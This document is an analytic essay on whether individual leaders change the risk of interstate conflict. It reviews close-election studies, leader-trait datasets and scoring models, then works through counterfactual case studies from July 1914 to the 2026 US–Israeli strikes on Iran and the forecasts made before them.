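In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Slightly different weather or a clearer ballot paper might have put Al Gore in office instead, with the same army, economy and enemies that Bush had. Nobody can observe what Gore would have done about Iraq, but a researcher can collect many close elections and compare countries where one side barely won with countries where it barely lost. The two groups should be alike in most other respects, as long as the margins are narrow and nobody rigged the counts.

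The political scientists Andrew Bertoli, Allan Dafoe and Robert Trager have used this approach to study whether changes of party and the choice between left and right affect international conflict. Of these designs, theirs is the closest to the question a forecaster faces before an election, because the outcome is conflict between states and the alternative leader is a real candidate who nearly won.

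A close-election study compares a winner with a defeated opponent, so it measures the effect of the party as well as the person. Separating the two would require close contests within one party, such as leadership elections or primaries, and few of those lead straight to power. The distinction hardly matters for a forecast about the next government, since the leader and the party will be in office together during any crisis.

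Grouping candidates by party can also hide differences between them, as averaging over assassinated leaders can. If some left-wing winners are more willing to use force than their opponents and others are less so, the average difference between left and right could be close to zero even though many of the elections mattered. A forecaster would then learn little from the winner's party alone and would need to know about the candidates themselves.

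## Whether a leader's past predicts the use of force

Evidence that leaders matter is of limited use to forecasters who can't tell before a crisis which leaders are dangerous. Traits such as narcissism are hard to judge, and historians have rated only a few American presidents on them. Biographical facts are much easier to find, such as whether a new prime minister served in the army or is over 70. Researchers can record these facts for thousands of leaders and check which ones are associated with the use of force.

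### Archigos and LEAD

Most of this work starts from Archigos, a dataset that Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza published in 2009. It lists each country's leaders, when each took and left power, and whether this happened through regular means, a coup or foreign intervention. The exact dates let researchers attribute a dispute to the right person in years when one leader replaced another.

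Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis compiled biographical data on more than 2,400 leaders in power between 1875 and 2004. Their dataset, Leader Experience and Attribute Descriptions (LEAD), records military service, combat, rebellion, schooling, occupation, marriages, children and parents. Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, reports that education, poverty and birth order mattered little for war. He also doubts some of the data on who started each war, which list Croatia's Franjo Tudjman as the initiator of the Bosnian war and assign little responsibility to Serbia's Slobodan Milosevic.

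The data cover 1875–2004, before Xi Jinping or Donald Trump took office. A forecaster who applies the results to either leader assumes that the same patterns still hold.

### Military service, rebellion and age

Scholars had long disagreed about whether soldiers make warlike leaders. Some thought military training makes people comfortable with force, while others thought soldiers know how much harm war does and try to avoid it. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) suggested that each side was describing a different group. Leaders who served without seeing combat would be comfortable with force but wouldn't have learned to fear war. Horowitz and Stam also expected former rebels to be dangerous, because rebellion usually fails and people who try it must be willing to take large risks.

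They estimated each group's yearly chance of starting a militarised interstate dispute, allowing for the country's power, its type of government and whether anyone had recently challenged it.

| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel who also served without combat | 24% |

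By their calculation, military service without combat raises the chance of a dispute by 55% compared with no service, and a rebel past raises it by 58%. The first figure may be somewhat high, because the estimate in their main regression multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 1.46, which would raise a 12% chance to about 17%, an increase of less than 40%. The 95% interval for that multiplier runs from roughly 1.1 to 1.9, so the effect could be anywhere from slight to large.

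The contrast between the two kinds of veteran also depends heavily on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, leaders who had served without combat started disputes in 24% of their years, combat veterans in 22% and leaders with no service in 14%. Combat veterans look peaceful only when the comparison adjusts for the countries they led. Even after that adjustment, they were more likely to start disputes in very autocratic countries and under military regimes, perhaps because those systems promote soldiers who became more aggressive through combat.

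Age is even easier to observe. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of countries between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. This is slightly surprising because many studies find that aggression declines with age, particularly in men, as Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2023) point out in *Leader age and international conflict*. Older leaders' concern about their legacy may outweigh that decline.

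In personalist regimes the pattern reversed, and the relative risk of conflict fell as the leader aged. But Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that autocrats become more likely to enter disputes the longer they rule, which makes an ageing autocrat hard to assess. Xi, for example, is 73 and has led his party for fourteen years. His age would lower the estimated risk of conflict, while his time in power would raise it. The two studies used different methods and regime categories, so a forecaster cannot simply add their results together.

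### Turning a life into a score

Looking at one trait at a time wastes information. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, combined many traits into one score for every national leader between 1875 and 2004. They treat willingness to use force as a latent variable, one that can't be observed directly but affects things that can.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. An examiner cannot see ability, but can infer it from a pupil's answers, giving more credit for questions that only able pupils get right. In Carter and Smith's version, the pupils are leaders and the questions are facts such as "served in the military" or "took power irregularly". The chance that leader *i* has characteristic *j* is

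P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

Here θ is the leader's willingness to use force, α is how high a leader must score on that scale before the characteristic becomes likely, and β is how sharply the characteristic separates hawks from doves. For military service, α is about 0.94 and β is about 1. A leader with the average score, 0, therefore has a 28% chance of having served, and a leader with a score of 2, at the top of the scale, has a 74% chance.

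The model then estimates a leader's score from the facts. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be a hawk with a score of +1 or a dove with a score of −1. By the formula, 51.5% of hawks and 12.6% of doves would have served. If this leader did serve, the chance that the leader is a hawk rises from 50% to 51.5 / (51.5 + 12.6), or about 80%. If not, it falls to about 36%. The full model does this for every possible score and all the characteristics together, while also estimating α and β. This gives each leader a range of plausible scores, which Carter and Smith report as an average and a standard deviation.

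The mathematics does not guarantee that the score measures hawkishness rather than, for example, military experience. Carter and Smith set the direction of the scale by starting Adolf Hitler at +1, the Dalai Lama at −1 and everyone else at 0. Their preferred version combines eleven facts about military service, rebellion and irregular entry to office with data on politics and psychology. But they had an index of leadership style for only 42 of their 2,965 leaders and a measure of the governing party's hawkishness for only 398, so for most leaders the score mainly reflects a military or rebel background.

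Some of the individual scores are odd as a result. Williams, in *Leaders and War*, reports that Bill Clinton, who bombed Serbia in 1999, has the lowest score, at −0.74. Franklin Roosevelt scores as slightly more dovish than Neville Chamberlain, while Jimmy Carter, who served in the navy, is on the hawkish side. The highest score, nearly 2, belongs to Georgios Kondylis, a little-known Greek general. Hitler, Mussolini and Tojo score high, as expected, though Hitler does so partly because of his starting value.

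### How much the score improves a forecast

Carter and Smith's score predicts disputes slightly better than military service alone. Their published results imply that a model with no information about the leader assigned an average probability (a geometric mean) of 61.6% to what actually happened in each year a leader was in office. Adding whether the leader served raises the average to 62.0%, and adding their preferred score instead of service raises it to 62.1%. For full international crises, which are rarer, the three figures are 82.4%, 82.6% and 82.8%.

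The gains are small, but with more than 10,000 leader-years they are far too consistent to be chance. Small gains are also normal when predicting rare events, so they do not show that structural factors would do better. They do suggest that knowing only whether a leader served gives a forecaster much of the score's predictive value.

Williams reanalysed the score using a different dataset of conflicts, allowing for a country's borders, whether it was a major power and how long it had been since it last started a conflict. He estimated that the most dovish leaders have about a 3% chance of starting an international conflict in a given year and the most hawkish about 6%.

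This doubling is of limited use in forecasting. An annual risk of 3% comes to about 11% over a four-year term, and 6% to about 22%, so even the most hawkish leader would probably not start a conflict. If such a leader did start one, there would still be a substantial chance that a dove would have done so too, since half the risk would exist under either leader.

The comparison between Clinton and Kondylis is also between extremes, and real choices are seldom that far apart. Most leaders sit close together on the dovish side of the scale. On Williams's estimates, two leaders one standard deviation apart near the middle would have yearly risks of roughly 3.6% and 4.3%, a gap of 0.7 percentage points before allowing for the uncertainty in each leader's score.

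The same trait could matter much more in a crisis that was already dangerous. If a typical dove had a 20% chance of attacking a rival's AI project during a standoff, doubling the odds would give a hawk a 33% chance. But this assumes that a ratio estimated mostly from quiet years also holds in a standoff. The difference between hawks and doves might be larger in a standoff because the leader decides personally, or smaller because the danger would alarm anyone.

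### Upbringing, education and the leader on the other side

Other researchers have looked for traits that countries are unlikely to choose leaders for when they expect a war. Psychologists and historians describe the American South as having a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult or lose standing. In *Honor and War*, Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey compared American presidents raised in the South with the rest. They found that disputes under Southern presidents were about twice as likely to involve the use of force and lasted about twice as long.

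Their result fits Yarhi-Milo's argument about reputation, but it comes from a few men in one country. Lyndon Johnson is a main example here and in the studies of narcissism and of self-monitoring, so the three sets of results are not independent.

Studying at a Western university may instead make leaders less likely to use force. In *Studying Leaders and Elites*, a survey of this research, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2020) describe a study by Joan Barceló which found that leaders who had studied in the West were more peaceful. Studying there might change a person's values or create useful friendships, or people who already liked the West might have been more likely to go. Whether a leader has a degree at all seems to make little difference to conflict.

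The effect of a leader's background might also depend on who leads the other country. In *Leader similarity and international conflict*, DiLorenzo and Rooney (2025) used 58 traits from LEAD to measure how alike two leaders were. Between 1946 and 2004, pairs with more similar backgrounds were less likely to have disputes of any severity, including wars. DiLorenzo and Rooney argue that people with similar lives trust each other more easily. Each leader would then find the other's claims and promises more believable, which would help with both of Fearon's problems.

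If DiLorenzo and Rooney are right, a replacement test needs to consider the leaders of both countries. A new American president could raise the risk of a crisis with China and lower it with Russia without being more or less hawkish than the last one. But similar leaders may come from similar countries, which tend to have better relations anyway. DiLorenzo and Rooney adjust for many such differences, but probably cannot account for all of them.

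Intelligence agencies also have to decide how much weight to give a foreign leader's past. Goldfien, Joseph and Krcmaric (2024), in *When do leader backgrounds matter*, study this using the President's Daily Brief, the American president's intelligence summary. Logically, a background should be most useful when a leader is new. Once a leader has been in power for ten years, analysts can examine the leader's decisions, and past military service matters much less. But a background can affect a crisis even if it doesn't predict the leader's behavior, because rivals may believe that it does. If Beijing expected a former soldier to strike first, it might prepare for a strike that the soldier never considered.

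### Selection and overlapping traits

Countries that expect trouble may choose soldiers to lead them. Horowitz and Stam checked whether this explained their result by looking only at leaders who took over through the regular process after their predecessor died of natural causes. Among these 102 leaders, military service without combat almost tripled the odds of starting a dispute, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 5.6 times.

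The evidence that veterans of any kind start more disputes is stronger than the evidence that combat makes them cautious. Combat veterans in the same group had odds of starting a dispute about 1.9 times as high as those of leaders with no service, though that estimate is less certain. In another test, restricted to countries with no dispute in the previous five years, the odds were 2.1 times as high for veterans without combat experience and 1.9 times as high for those with it.

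Krcmaric and colleagues add that a natural death makes the timing of a succession random, but not the choice of successor, since somebody chose the vice-president who takes over. People also choose many of their own experiences. Those who join an army or a rebellion may have been bolder to begin with, and the experience may not have changed them.

A forecaster can tolerate this last problem because, as Krcmaric and colleagues note, a background that has no effect of its own may still help to predict behaviour, as a falling barometer predicts rain. But the link can break when conditions change. Military service reveals little about a leader's character where every young man is conscripted, but it may reveal more where only volunteers serve. A pattern that comes partly from the age of mass conscription may therefore not fit leaders who grew up after it.

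Researchers have tested many other traits. *The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making*, by Calin and Prins, examines whether American presidents had held executive office before, and other studies have tried childhood exposure to war, business careers and parents' divorce. If someone tests 36 unrelated, useless traits at the usual 5% threshold, there is an 84% chance that at least one will seem to matter. The main result on service without combat is stronger than that threshold requires, but the best of 36 useless traits would still look at least as strong about 23% of the time. This standard is harsh for Horowitz and Stam, who had a theory about this trait, but fair for a forecaster who searches the literature for anything significant.

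Many of the traits also occur together. Someone who seizes power in a coup is often a career officer with a military education, and often rules without a parliament. If coup leaders and career officers each start twice as many disputes as other leaders, a career officer who led a coup will not necessarily start four times as many. Similarly, Carter and Smith's score can count one long army career several times. Their formula treats each characteristic as separate evidence once the leader's hawkishness is known, even though nobody can win a war as a soldier without having served.

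### Fitting the past and predicting new cases

All these studies look for traits that were associated with past disputes. According to slides from the forecasting firm Parus Analytics, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) concluded that models built on significance tests do not predict well, because such tests were never meant to measure prediction. A trait can have a clearly nonzero effect that is too weak to change any forecast. A model with many traits can also fit chance patterns in the period it was built on, and then predict new cases less well than a model without those traits.

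A better test would be to estimate one model with leaders' traits and another without them, using only data up to, say, 1980, and then compare their forecasts for 1981 to 2004. The main tests in Horowitz and Stam and in Carter and Smith instead use the same years to estimate the models and to test them.

Carter and Smith also used data on which leaders started disputes, the outcome being predicted, to build some versions of their score. They were unsure whether being a lawyer, an orphan or a parent of several children should count as hawkish, so they checked how such traits correlated with starting disputes and reversed fourteen of them accordingly. Their preferred version avoids this by leaving those traits out. But they also defend their choice of statistical assumptions partly by arguing that the alternatives predicted the same disputes less well. When they removed the upper limit on the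 weights in one version, military service received a weight nine times that of any other trait.

Forecasters have decent evidence that leaders with some backgrounds were involved in more disputes, but no good reason yet to assume that adding those backgrounds to a model will improve forecasts of new cases. Only a modest adjustment seems defensible for a leader who was once a rebel or who served in the military without seeing combat.

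### Whether dictators can be predicted at all

Some scholars think weak data is only part of the difficulty. In *Unpredictable Dictators* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Keren Yarhi-Milo and Laura Resnick Samotin argue that no model can truly predict what a leader will do, and that autocrats are the hardest to predict. Analysts usually assume that a leader will weigh costs and benefits roughly as the analysts themselves would. In 1989 American intelligence judged that Saddam Hussein's need to rebuild his army and repay his debts from the war with Iran would keep him from attacking Kuwait, but he saw Kuwait's oil as the way to pay those debts.

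Some argue that studying a leader's psychology helps only somewhat in predicting whether that leader will use force. Fear can make one leader back down and another attack, and it can affect the same leader differently on different days. Dictators also face fewer checks and hear less dissent. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, only a few top officials seem to have known Vladimir Putin's plans, and Russian soldiers had orders to pack dress uniforms for a victory parade in Kyiv.

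Yarhi-Milo and Samotin still want analysts to list the mistakes an adversary could make and watch for signs of each, such as troop movements or stockpiles of food and oil. American intelligence did this successfully before the invasion of Ukraine, while the French and German governments still expected peace. Their best example shows that analysts can fairly easily predict a dictator's actions weeks ahead by watching his army, even if those actions were hard to predict from his character years earlier. An AI crisis might give less warning of this kind, because preparations for a cyberattack on a data centre are much easier to hide than 100,000 soldiers.

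Mearsheimer and Rosato present the main opposing view in *How States Think*. They hold that most states are rational most of the time, and that scholars can understand and predict states only if this is so. Luciani (2023), in *Was Putin's decision to invade Ukraine actually irrational*, summarises their position that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was both rational and predictable, because losing Ukraine to the West would have shifted the balance of power towards NATO. In *Thinking Like a State* (2023), a debate with Yarhi-Milo, they cited a 2008 message from William Burns, then American ambassador in Moscow, that Ukrainian membership of NATO was the brightest of red lines for the Russian elite, "not just Putin". If Burns was right, another plausible Russian leader might have invaded too.

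Mearsheimer and Rosato count a decision as rational if it rests on a credible theory of world politics and follows a genuine debate. Yarhi-Milo replied that it is nearly impossible to check whether a debate in a dictatorship was genuine. Three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council, and every member agreed with him. She also cited experiments in which groups were no less biased than individuals in foreign policy decisions. She asked how anyone could know beforehand that Washington would be rational about China, given that Mearsheimer and Rosato think it was irrational about Iraq in 2003.

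Her last question raises the most serious problem for a forecaster, because Mearsheimer and Rosato accept several theories as credible, both realist and liberal, and these often recommend different policies. Even if every leader were rational, a forecaster would still need to know what each one believed, as with Kennedy and Johnson over China's bomb. Burns's message is more useful here than the general theory because it is evidence that many Russians who might have replaced Putin shared his view of Ukraine, though it doesn't show that they would all have gone to war over it.

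Mistakes may also follow patterns. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, model a dictator who represses opponents and so has more to lose if he falls. He therefore values loyalty over competence in his subordinates, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. A leader who believes that war is coming anyway also has little reason to hold back. Tierney (2024) argues that such fatalism, the belief that events are out of a leader's hands, is more likely when leaders face a bad outcome, such as a war, and think it is close.

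Neither argument lets an analyst predict a date or a target, but both describe conditions to look for. If a dictator has spent years replacing experts with loyalists and has begun to describe a conflict as inevitable, the estimated probability that he will use force should be higher than his military record alone would suggest. The estimate should also be less certain, because the same conditions make his decisions harder to foresee.

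## What particular crises show

Data on thousands of leaders can show that some kinds of leader fight more often than others, but not whether a different person would have avoided a particular war. Judging that requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, and people can easily imagine one that suits their favourite theory.

### Rules for a fair counterfactual

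Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, hold counterfactual claims to standards, as with any other argument. A basic rule is to change as little of history as possible. A few hundred more votes in Florida would be a small change, but removing Germany's general staff would alter so much else that nobody could say what would have followed.

As in the replacement test, the analyst then has to name a likely replacement and should check what that person was saying at the time. Statements made before the outcome are much better evidence than later ones, because people tend to remember opposing a war once it has gone badly.

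These rules can conflict. Replacing a president with the vice-president requires changing only one day of history, but replacing them with the defeated candidate requires changing history from the election onward, and the crisis might then never have arisen.

### July 1914

Wilhelm II of Germany helped start the crisis that led to the First World War. On 5 July 1914, a week after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, he promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. He gave this "blank cheque" before consulting his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Wilhelm had backed down in earlier confrontations, but the next day he told the industrialist Gustav Krupp that he would not do so this time. His remark sounds like the concern for reputation that Yarhi-Milo studied in American presidents.

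On 28 July, the day Austria declared war on Serbia, Wilhelm read Serbia's reply to the Austrian ultimatum, wrote that every reason for war had gone, and proposed that Austria occupy Belgrade and negotiate. Bethmann passed the proposal to Vienna late and left out Wilhelm's view that war was no longer necessary.

On 1 August a misleading telegram from London suggested that France might stay neutral, and Wilhelm told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that it could not be done. The army's only ready plan began with an attack on France through Belgium. Wilhelm held up the advance for a few hours, until London corrected the misunderstanding, and then let Moltke go ahead.

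Nicholas II of Russia had much the same experience. He ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and ordered it again the next day under pressure from his ministers. Germany's plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so Russian mobilisation left the German generals unwilling to wait. They also expected that within a few years Russia would be too strong to fight, which is Fearon's shift-of-power problem.

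If Wilhelm had died that June, his eldest son would have succeeded him, with the same chancellor and chief of staff. The crown prince openly sided with nationalists who wanted a harder line, and in July Bethmann asked the Kaiser to stop his son from encouraging them. The crown prince would probably have given Austria the same promise and been less likely to have second thoughts. By this test, Wilhelm made little difference to the outbreak of war, and may have made it slightly less likely.

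Replacing Wilhelm earlier gives a different answer. His father, Frederick III, admired Britain and died of cancer in 1888 after 99 days on the throne. Wilhelm then dismissed Otto von Bismarck, let a treaty with Russia lapse and built a fleet that alarmed Britain. The resulting alliances, which looked like structural factors by 1914, were partly his work. But if Frederick had lived, Germany would have had 26 years to diverge from its actual course, so nobody can say whether the July crisis would have happened.

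Franz Ferdinand may have mattered more than any other individual in the crisis that followed his murder. He had repeatedly opposed the war with Serbia that the Austrian chief of staff had urged for years. The murder gave Austria-Hungary a reason to attack and removed the person best placed to object.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He secretly recorded many of his meetings over the next thirteen days, so historians can compare his choices with what his advisers recommended before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

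On the first day Kennedy also leaned towards an air strike. Within a week he had settled on a naval blockade, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb and one of them, Curtis LeMay, compared the blockade to appeasing Hitler. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of the advisers objected that this would betray an ally, but Kennedy kept answering that most people would think it a fair trade. The same day a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane and killed the pilot. The group had provisionally agreed to bomb the launch site if that happened, but Kennedy did not order the strike.

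That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert to promise the Soviet ambassador secretly that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. A small group of senior advisers approved the promise, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had supported the blockade from early on. Some of Kennedy's advisers were cautious, and another president could have listened to them too.

Vice-President Johnson was the obvious replacement for Kennedy. On the first day of the crisis he saw little use in consulting Congress or allies before acting, and on 27 October he warned that concessions over Turkey could unravel American foreign policy. Kennedy left him out of the meeting that approved the promise. Johnson might have been more careful if the decision had been his, as he was over China's nuclear bomb two years later. But judging by the record, he was less likely than Kennedy to offer the trade.

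Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election, is a worse choice of replacement. He advised Kennedy in April 1961 to find a legal pretext and invade Cuba. If he had been president and followed his own advice, there might have been no Cuban missile crisis for him to manage.

An attack on Cuba would have been more dangerous than its supporters knew. About 40,000 Soviet troops were there, several times the American estimate, and they had short-range nuclear weapons. If Johnson had been even 20 percentage points more likely than Kennedy to bomb, that difference could have mattered more than almost anything else in this report.

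The evidence for a large leader effect is at least as good on the Soviet side. Khrushchev himself came up with the idea of sending the missiles in the spring of 1962. His colleague Anastas Mikoyan warned against it, but the others went along with the plan. When they removed Khrushchev in 1964, the charges they prepared included recklessness over Cuba. That charge was convenient by then, but Mikoyan gave his warning before the missiles were sent. Khrushchev also ended the crisis by agreeing on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, before any American attack.

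On 19 September 1962, about four weeks before Kennedy saw the photographs, an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because doing so would be out of keeping with its past behaviour. That behaviour was a reasonable base rate for the Soviet Union as a state, but the analysts missed that Khrushchev had a new idea and that nobody around him would stop it.

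### Iraq in 2003

Frank Harvey's argument that a President Gore would also have invaded Iraq follows the rules for counterfactuals fairly closely. He changes the result in Florida and keeps the attacks of 11 September 2001. He was arguing against what Dalhousie University's *Gore of War?* (2009) describes as a popular consensus. According to Harvey's *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2012), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who reviewed Harvey's book, admitted that his first reaction was to scoff.

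Gore had been somewhat hawkish. As a senator he voted for the 1991 Gulf War, and in February 2002 he said that a final reckoning with Iraq's government should be on the table. His running mate, Joseph Lieberman, wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power. Harvey's *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011) adds that Gore's likely advisers shared his belief in assertive diplomacy through the United Nations. Hillary Clinton and John Kerry voted in October 2002 to authorise force in support of weapons inspections, and Harvey sees no reason why they would have refused the same policy from a Democratic president.

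On this account, Gore would have asked Congress for authority, sent inspectors back to Iraq with an army behind them, received only partial cooperation, and found it very hard to bring the army home.

But in a speech in San Francisco in September 2002, Gore argued that the course Bush had chosen could seriously damage the campaign against terrorism. Harvey can reply that an opposition politician has reasons to criticise that a president would not have. The vote in Congress is ambiguous too, because most Democratic senators supported the authorisation while most House Democrats opposed it.

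Saunders gave a stronger reply in a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that Democrats who voted for war were reacting to a president who had already put Iraq on the agenda. She finds it difficult to imagine Gore doing the same. She also applies her own theory, arguing that a president who thought a war in Iraq had to include rebuilding the country might have judged it too hard, while one who expected a quick, surgical operation might have gone in, as Bush did.

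Her first reply matters because Harvey's account is a chain of steps. Suppose there are five, and each is 80% likely once the one before has happened. The chance of all five is then only 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. Harvey could fairly say that the later steps are closer to 95% likely, since momentum builds as troops deploy. The chance of four such steps is about 81%. But if Gore had only a 40% chance of taking the first step, the chance of all five is again about 33%.

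Bombing was also an obvious alternative to invasion. In December 1998, when Gore was vice-president, the Clinton administration bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed inspectors. Gore would probably have confronted Saddam, and quite possibly bombed Iraq again, but an invasion seems much less likely under him than under Bush.

### Ukraine in 2022

Forecasts before Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 differed widely, even though everyone could see the troops. President Joe Biden said on 18 February that he was convinced Putin had decided to attack. A few days earlier, Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, had called an invasion "highly likely". British intelligence uses that phrase for probabilities of 80% to 90%, but Wallace was talking to a newspaper and may not have meant it so exactly. Estimates on public forecasting sites rose through January and February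 but remained short of certainty until the last days.

French intelligence did not expect Russia to invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

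The invasion surprised investors as well. Moscow's main share index fell by 33% that day, so if it stood at 100 the day before, it was worth 67 with an invasion. If investors thought it would be worth 110 if the danger passed, the price of 100 implies a probability *p* of invasion for which 67*p* + 110(1 − *p*) = 100, so *p* is about 23%. If they thought it would be worth 130, *p* is about 48%. These figures are rough, because some of the fall came from the scale of the invasion and the expected sanctions, but investors with a lot of money at stake evidently did not think invasion was close to certain.

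The French correctly judged that invading Ukraine would take a heavy toll on Russia, and it was far heavier than Putin expected. But they were wrong about whether he would invade. American officials correctly predicted the invasion, but they thought Kyiv might fall within days.

French analysts seem to have gone wrong by assuming that Putin saw the costs as they did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an invasion was 5% if he expected a long war and 80% if he expected a short one. Analysts who were 90% sure he expected a long war would forecast 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. If they had been 50% sure, they would have forecast 42.5%, with the same view of his character and of the Ukrainian army. They could have used a psychological profile to estimate how much risk he would accept, but not to learn what his officials were telling him about Ukraine.

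Much of the error therefore concerned Putin's information, but some concerned what he wanted. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. A forecaster who took it seriously would have expected him to sacrifice more for control of Ukraine than a leader worried only about NATO would. American intelligence did not need this insight because it had access to Russian plans.

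It is harder to judge whether another Russian leader would have invaded. The prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, would have become acting president if Putin had died. He had built his career in tax administration and had said little about Ukraine. Reuters later reported that Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak had reached a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO and that Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied the report. If it is true, at least one senior official thought Russia could get its main demand without a full-scale war. But Nikolai Patrushev, who ran the Security Council, was at least as hostile to the West as Putin, and Burns's 2008 message suggests that the Russian elite shared Putin's objection to Ukrainian membership of NATO. Most successors would likely have pursued a hostile policy towards Ukraine but probably would not have tried to seize Kyiv.

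### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fullest account of how Donald Trump decided to attack is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), which reprints New York Times reporting.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, suggested at the White House on 11 February that a joint attack could bring down the Islamic Republic. He argued that delay would let Iran build more missiles and put its nuclear programme out of reach. The same reasoning might lead a state to attack a rival's AI project. American intelligence officers reported the next day that killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's forces were achievable, but that the hopes for an uprising and a new government were detached from reality. The CIA director called the plans for regime change "farcical". Trump said regime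 change would be "their problem" and stayed interested in killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's forces.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was the strongest supporter of war in the cabinet. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, preferred to keep up economic and diplomatic pressure but did not try to talk Trump out of attacking. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that a war would use up scarce munitions and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, but made no recommendation. Vice-President JD Vance objected most. At the last meeting, on 26 February, he told Trump that it was a bad idea but that he would support it. Trump gave the order the next afternoon, 22 minutes before Caine's deadline.

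The intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, was not at that meeting. She had told Trump days earlier that killing Khamenei could produce a harder-line government and that Iran would probably move to close the strait, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports that Trump had also cut back the National Security Council, which normally coordinates such decisions, leaving fewer experts to shape Iran policy. Just Security, a national security law site, argues that intelligence agencies gave warning at each stage and the president chose the more welcome account. This looks much like the arrangement Jost found most likely to produce bad decisions, though here the warnings did reach the president.

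These accounts depend heavily on anonymous officials, who had reasons to exaggerate their doubts once the war had lasted longer than Trump promised. Vance's opposition is better documented than most. Ten days into the war, Trump himself said Vance had been "maybe less enthusiastic about going" (Sloan 2026, *Trump admits Vance was ‘philosophically a little bit different than me’*).

Vance would also succeed Trump under the Constitution, and he was in the room and gave his opinion before the attack, so this case comes close to an ideal replacement test. He wanted no strikes at all, and failing that, limited ones, although in January he had privately encouraged Trump to punish Iran for killing protesters. When he saw that Trump had made up his mind, he argued for striking fast and hard. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that all of Trump's closest aides ended up supporting a war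 that few of them had first thought necessary. As president, Vance might well have bombed something in Iran, but he probably would not have started a war to destroy its leadership and armed forces.

Some evidence suggests that the leader mattered less than this. Iran was weaker than it had been for decades. Israel might have attacked alone, and the White House counsel argued that if it did, the United States should join in. Political Wire's *Pentagon Dispute in Trump’s First War Foreshadowed Iran* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some American commanders had wanted to strike Iran since early 2025. Had Kamala Harris won the 2024 election, she would have faced many of the same pressures. She had named Iran as America's greatest adversary during the campaign, though she had not committed to using force.

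Trump's character alone doesn't explain the timing either. In mid-January, after several advisers urged caution, he decided against attacking Iran because he thought the consequences would be too great (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Nightly's *All the President's men* attributes his later decision to attack partly to the confidence he gained from capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But that capture was on 3 January, before he held back. Between the two decisions, more forces arrived, Netanyahu made his presentation, and intelligence showed that Khamenei would soon meet other leaders above ground.

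In May Trump put off new strikes on Iran, partly because Gulf leaders feared Iranian retaliation, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). He said he had been an hour from giving the order, but American officials said he hadn't decided to strike at all. A leader's own account of a near miss also seems to be weak evidence of how close he came to acting.

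### What forecasters expected in Iran

Forecasters did fairly well on whether the attack would happen. In early December 2025, the crowd on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave an Israeli strike on Iran before 7 March only an 11% chance. By the end of January, the energy analyst Bob McNally put the odds of an American strike at 75% in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, published estimates from a team of experienced forecasters. MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets* and bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported prices from Polymarket, where people bet on events.

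| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Deadline for an American strike | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Bob McNally | "coming days to weeks" | 75% |
| 16 February | Sentinel | End of March | 48% |
| 18 February | Polymarket | End of March | 60% |
| 21 February | Good Judgment Open | Before 26 December | 75% |
| 23 February | Polymarket | 27 February | 13% |
| 23 February | Sentinel | 8 March | 38% |
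| 23 February | Sentinel | End of March | 66% |

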